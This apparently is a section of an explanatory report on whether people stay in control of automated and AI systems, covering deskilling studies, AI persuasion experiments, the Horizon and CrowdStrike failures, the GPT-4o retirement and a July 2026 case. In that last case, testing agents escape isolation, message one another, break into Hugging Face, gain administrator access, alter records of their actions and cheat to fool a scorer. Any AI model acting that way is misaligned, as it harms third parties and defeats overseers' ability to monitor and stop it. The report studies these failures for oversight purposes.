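Experience helped in most of these experiments, so it matters whether people keep their skills once a machine does the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to find adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 procedures. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the clinics introduced it and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

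The true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to the confidence interval reported by HMP Global Learning Network. The study compared different patients in different months and was not randomised. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but something else at the clinics may have changed. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, told Scientific American that more studies need to confirm the effect and that no established remedy exists.

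Patients seem to benefit when the AI is on. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40% to 55% and from 20% to 29%. If both findings hold, a clinic does better than before while its AI works, but worse than before if the AI fails. This would be a mild form of dependence, since the doctors could still do the procedure without the AI, but switching it off would harm their patients more than it would have when the clinic first got it.

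Beginners may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code), randomly assigning them to work with or without a chatbot that could write the answers. Those with the chatbot were not significantly faster, and they averaged about four points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need for finding faults in AI-written code.

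How people used the chatbot seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Four participants who had it write everything scored 39% on average, while seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors scored 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. But participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have done better because they were more interested in learning.

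In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about a quarter still did. The pilots were not designed to measure this. Some of these people were presumably just saving time, but the result is a problem for any plan that relies on staff practising without AI.

Agents that write the code themselves may leave people with even less understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. The researchers randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, general examples. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent,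 the students who had used it did slightly better because they had better code to start from. After the researchers allowed for this, the students who had used the agent did worse, though they still preferred it.

All these experiments lasted a few hours at most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those connected to elite contests, possibly because such contests admit only people who have learned to work unaided. The study is observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet proved that AI is eroding learning at scale, partly because companies and governments measure how much people use AI far more closely than what they learn.

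### Talking a supervisor round

A person supervising an AI system might notice a problem and still let the system persuade her that it doesn't matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people were randomly assigned to chat by text with either an AI or a human persuader. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions on British policy questions 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale than a chat about a neutral subject did. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the last experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

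The AI's main advantage was volume. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The AI's false claims were about as persuasive as its true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which would leave a listener 23 seconds to check each one in a typical 14-minute conversation.

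Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for a supervisor than for a voter, because an engineer who approves a system and later changes her mind does not thereby undo what the system has already done.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. They randomly chose some of the chatbots to argue covertly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support had shifted by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could be due to chance. Some of the other users, chosen at random, had one open conversation on the subject, which shifted their support by 21 points.

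This is partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people with a persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. On the researchers' more precise scale, covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. If the whole covert effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, it would be 0.057 for them, still only about a sixth of the open conversation's effect, so lack of exposure does not explain the whole difference. The people who did encounter the subject heard the arguments in just a few conversations, often as a passing remark.

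This is reassuring about the risk of an AI secretly persuading a whole population, but less so about a director who has to sign an AI's purchase order, because the AI can argue directly for the purchase. However, a director also has expertise, a reason to be suspicious and a job to lose, whereas the participants had little at stake. No participant in either study was deciding whether to approve an AI's work. The researchers also told the chatbots what to argue for, so neither study shows whether a misaligned system would try to persuade its supervisors.

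### What makes a machine's mistakes easy to catch

People corrected machines best when they did not have to spot the mistake unaided, as when checks failed in the Python tasks. Feedback also seems to help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden faults participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of the increase. Their confidence became no more accurate. People also have an advantage when they have kept the relevant skill. Bird watchers, for example, can recognize a robin without an AI, and the human-AI pairs that did better than either member alone were mostly those in which the person was the better judge.

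Screening for breast cancer has all of these advantages, which approving a new AI model largely lacks:

| Task | Can someone check the answer? | Do missed mistakes come to light? | Can people do it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | Yes, with further tests | Many do, when women are diagnosed between screenings | Yes |
| Code that fails a check | Yes, at once | Rarely missed | Yes, for small programs |
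| Code that passes a check | Only by reading it closely or writing new tests | Perhaps, once people use it | Depends on the programmer |
| Approving a successor AI model | Only in part | Perhaps not, if the model behaves well whenever people test it | Doubtful for the largest models |

The last row is a judgment, since nobody has tested it in an experiment. A company could do so by adapting the method of the Python study. It could plant known faults in the work that AI agents send for review, count how many its staff catch, and compare the results from year to year as staff do less of the work themselves. It could also record what happens after a reviewer objects. People in these experiments could reject a suggestion or correct code, but no employer could overrule them and release the system.

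## Cases in which people were in the loop

Outside an experiment, an employer can overrule someone who finds a fault, and customers can oppose a decision to switch a system off. Case reports record these conflicts over months or years, but they are a poor guide to how often supervision fails, because people mostly investigate systems that have already done harm.

Investigators also depend on the records they can get. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a framework for explaining agents' failures that considers the tools an agent can use and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Horizon and the CrowdStrike outage, the two oldest cases here, left no such reasoning because they involved ordinary programs with no goals. They are good evidence about people who depend on computers, but very weak evidence about AI that works against people.

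### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999 the British Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system from a company that later became part of Fujitsu. Postmasters run most branches under contract. Every four or five weeks, each postmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed £20,000 in cash and the postmaster had £18,000, the Post Office could demand the £2,000 difference from them.

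Horizon sometimes recorded money that had never existed. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes a clerk who tried to add £100 to a customer's account. The attempt failed, but Horizon displayed a success message, so the clerk took the customer's £100. When the clerk found that the balance hadn't changed, they repeated the transaction. The branch had received £100, but Horizon recorded £200. Fujitsu suggested in its notes that the clerk might have made a mistake, although the system's own log showed that the first attempt had failed.

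Fraser, the High Court judge who heard the postmasters' case, found about 30 bugs that could affect branch accounts. He accepted evidence that at least 22 of these bugs had done lasting damage to the accounts.

Postmasters were in the loop because they had to balance the accounts, but they could not inspect the software that produced the figures. Fujitsu's support staff could see much more, and could change a branch's accounts remotely without the postmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses first denied this in writing and accepted it only in later statements. Until 2012, everyone in the support team had wider access than Fujitsu's own rules allowed.

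The Post Office could have stopped treating Horizon's figures as proof. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the system was introduced that it could show false losses. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry has not yet published its full account of who knew what. Its chair wrote in July that the five remaining volumes were still some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

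Courts could have caught the errors too, but the law made this harder. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records as evidence. The Law Gazette reports that Parliament then dropped this requirement, as the Post Office had wanted. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, explains that courts have since treated a computer as reliable unless someone produces evidence that it isn't. A postmaster who could not examine Horizon had little chance of producing such evidence. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon's data.

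A system that is nearly always right can still produce mostly false accusations. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts 12 times a year, and bugs cause a false shortfall one time in 1,000. The system is right 99.9% of the time and produces 120 false shortfalls a year. If thefts by postmasters cause another 40, three quarters of all shortfalls are false. These numbers are imaginary, but even a court that knew Horizon usually worked would need the real ones to judge how likely a shortfall was to be theft.

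Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they started using Horizon. About 555 of them eventually sued the Post Office and won in 2019. By 2025, the inquiry counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation. Some had gone to prison or become bankrupt, and some had died before courts quashed their convictions. As the Post Office's chair, Railton admitted in his statement *We apologise unreservedly* that it "did not listen to postmasters".

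People have corrected many of the injustices, but some of the harm is permanent. The Post Office still uses a version of Horizon, and the inquiry's chair is no longer sure that it is much more reliable than earlier versions. The legal presumption is also still in force. In a House of Lords debate in March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a computer's mistake without proper access to the system that made it.

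The Post Office never lost control of Horizon, its accounting system, because it could always have corrected an account or dropped a prosecution. Automation bias may explain why some auditors and jurors trusted Horizon's figures, but not why people who had evidence of bugs kept defending those figures. The case strongly supports the claim that people can take part in a process without controlling it. Postmasters took part in every step of the accounting but could not get anyone to act when it went wrong.

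### The CrowdStrike outage

The Post Office had years to act, but CrowdStrike, an American security company, had only minutes. Its Falcon program runs deep inside the Windows operating system to look for attacks, and a fault there can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent Falcon a faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, more than eight million machines crashed, which works out to about 1,700 for every second the update was available.

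CrowdStrike's staff decided when to release the update, but they relied on tests from March. SecurityWeek reports that the program that checked the update and the one that used it were written with different assumptions about its inputs. When Falcon loaded the update, it tried to read memory it should not have, a situation no test had covered. Chip companies also use one program to check another's work, and the CrowdStrike failure shows that such a check can fail without either program hiding anything.

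Staff at the airlines, hospitals and other organisations that used Falcon were not in the loop. Because the update arrived automatically, many of them learned of it when their computers crashed. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* describes television stations going off air, flights being disrupted and hospitals cancelling appointments.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had. Many of these could not start properly, so technicians had to fix them by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing all eight million would have taken two million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work for one person. Thousands of organisations shared the work, so they finished most of it quickly. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) states that about 99% of the affected program's installations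 were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete.

The dependence was severe, but people regained control because they knew where the computers were and how to repair them, and the faulty file did not interfere with their work. If organisations had dismissed the technicians, or if the fault had been an AI agent copying itself to new machines, the repair could have taken far longer or failed.

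### The model that users wanted back

In both earlier cases, people wanted to undo what a computer had done, whereas in this one they wanted an AI model back. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. After users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

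OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o again. The #keep4o campaign called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Users in China, who had to get around a block to reach ChatGPT, threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model*, 2026). Others tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). OpenAI removed the model on 13 February, though developers could still use it through a separate service.

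GPT-4o contributed by answering users in a people-pleasing style it had acquired in training. The users chose to protest, write to investors and build replacements. None of these accounts reports that GPT-4o asked anyone to keep it running or had a plan to survive. OpenAI never lost control, because it could see the protests and had full power to switch the model off, which it eventually did in ChatGPT.

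The case is better evidence that a model can stay in use longer without trying to. A company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to keep models that customers like, even if those models have no goals. By February, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that is still 100,000 of every 100 million users. The figure probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

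But OpenAI gave low use as its reason for the final withdrawal of GPT-4o, and nobody had discovered that the model was about to cause a disaster. The protests therefore don't show what OpenAI would have done in an emergency, when it would have had a much stronger reason to ignore them.

### Agents that hire people

People can also work for an AI agent without knowing much about its purpose. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early February 2026, lets agents advertise physical tasks such as collecting a parcel. An agent searches for people by skill, location and price, and pays them when the work is done. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the agent usually acts for a company or developer that connected it to the site.

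The site has attracted many more workers than tasks. Soon after it opened, it claimed over 70,000 registered people, but Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reported that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles and that about 70 agents were connected. Thirty people applied for a task that offered $40 for collecting a parcel from a post office, but it remained undone. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes looking for work there and earning nothing.

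By July RentAHuman claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups. That is evidence that people are curious or want work, but much weaker evidence that agents are hiring them. In a description for Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the company says it now uses the site for live projects, such as collecting data for AI and robotics companies and experimenting with an AI-managed laundromat. It says these projects are partly a way to learn how agents handle money and recover from mistakes. They sound like early trials, and the company gives no count of completed jobs.

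A worker on RentAHuman sees the task and the payment but may not see what the task is for. She can refuse it, but when 30 people apply for one errand, her refusal would make little difference. The company or developer behind the agent has much more control, because it can change the agent's instructions or stop paying. There is no sign that people have lost this control on the site.

The site makes one step in the takeover arguments easier to believe, because a power-seeking AI could hire people through an ordinary marketplace without first persuading them to support it. It would still need money and an account, and the unfinished errand suggests that finding applicants is easier than getting a job done.

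### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The clearest case involving AI agents happened inside OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An experimental research model led most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The tests used weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have, so the case is poor evidence of how often the products misbehave.

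The main published accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Together they give this sequence:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and used the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the people who led the response in July did not know how serious it was |
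| 27 June | Used their messages to help them move through the network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Got back in touch with one another and broke into Hugging Face | They did not know about the attack |
| 17 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own systems again | They asked Hugging Face whether its newly announced breach had affected OpenAI's data |
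| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems | They investigated a new alert, began stopping the tests, traced the attack and announced it |

OpenAI's staff had more power than the postmasters or the imaginary lender's loan officers, because they could stop the tests. They failed to do so in June because they misjudged what they had seen, and during the Hugging Face attack because they had not seen what was happening. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, nine days before OpenAI connected its tests with the breach.

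METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's request. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The investigators could read the agents' chains of thought, which is unusually good evidence, but the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, and some agents had altered records of their own actions. OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't check how clearly it told them what was forbidden.

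The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. This was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found.

In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says that the system had not "gone rogue" but had cheated to do what it was asked. He is right that nothing here looks like a plan to rule people, but an AI can take actions that people would have forbidden without wanting power over them. The agents broke into another company's computers, and some recognised in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised.

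An agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not include harming a real company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on, although no person had approved anything. Some other agents called the attack unethical and refused to join, but the rest continued.

### Whether self-improvement played a part

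The agents in the July attack escaped their test environment with the abilities they already had. OpenAI's account of the attack describes no model that rewrote itself or trained a successor, although Scribner's September report for Axios connected recent cyber incidents with fears of recursive self-improvement.

The agents did become more capable as a group, because when one found a weakness or a password, it would post it and others would use it. OpenAI had also given some agents an unusually large amount of computing power to reason about their tasks. The agents' cooperation is a small real example of Karnofsky's argument from numbers, with hundreds of agents instead of hundreds of millions. Nobody had told them to cooperate in this way, so it is stronger evidence for his assumption about coordination than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project.

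Training had made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that in one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tried to get around the limits of their environment. Some received rewards for results they had obtained this way, which would have taught the model to do it more. People had designed that training but did not intend this effect. AI may have helped to build the research model, so the case does not show that human work alone can produce such a system. It does support the claim that AI can escape people's control, at least for a time, without improving itself.

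Poor security also contributed. Scribner reports that independent security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in the same month. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models hacked real systems during tests. These are only the incidents that companies found and disclosed. Nobody can calculate how often agents escape without knowing how many tests the companies ran.

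OpenAI regained control by stopping the tests and locking away the research model's weights. It also paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, at what it called significant cost. Hugging Face could not undo the theft of its private data, but people could stop the agents without shutting down anything that society depended on. This was a serious but temporary failure rather than a full loss of control.

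OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from that attack, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, by contrast, they let the test continue while its significance was unclear. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown, because agents can act faster than people can investigate. People would then set the rules in advance but no longer decide whether to stop a particular system.
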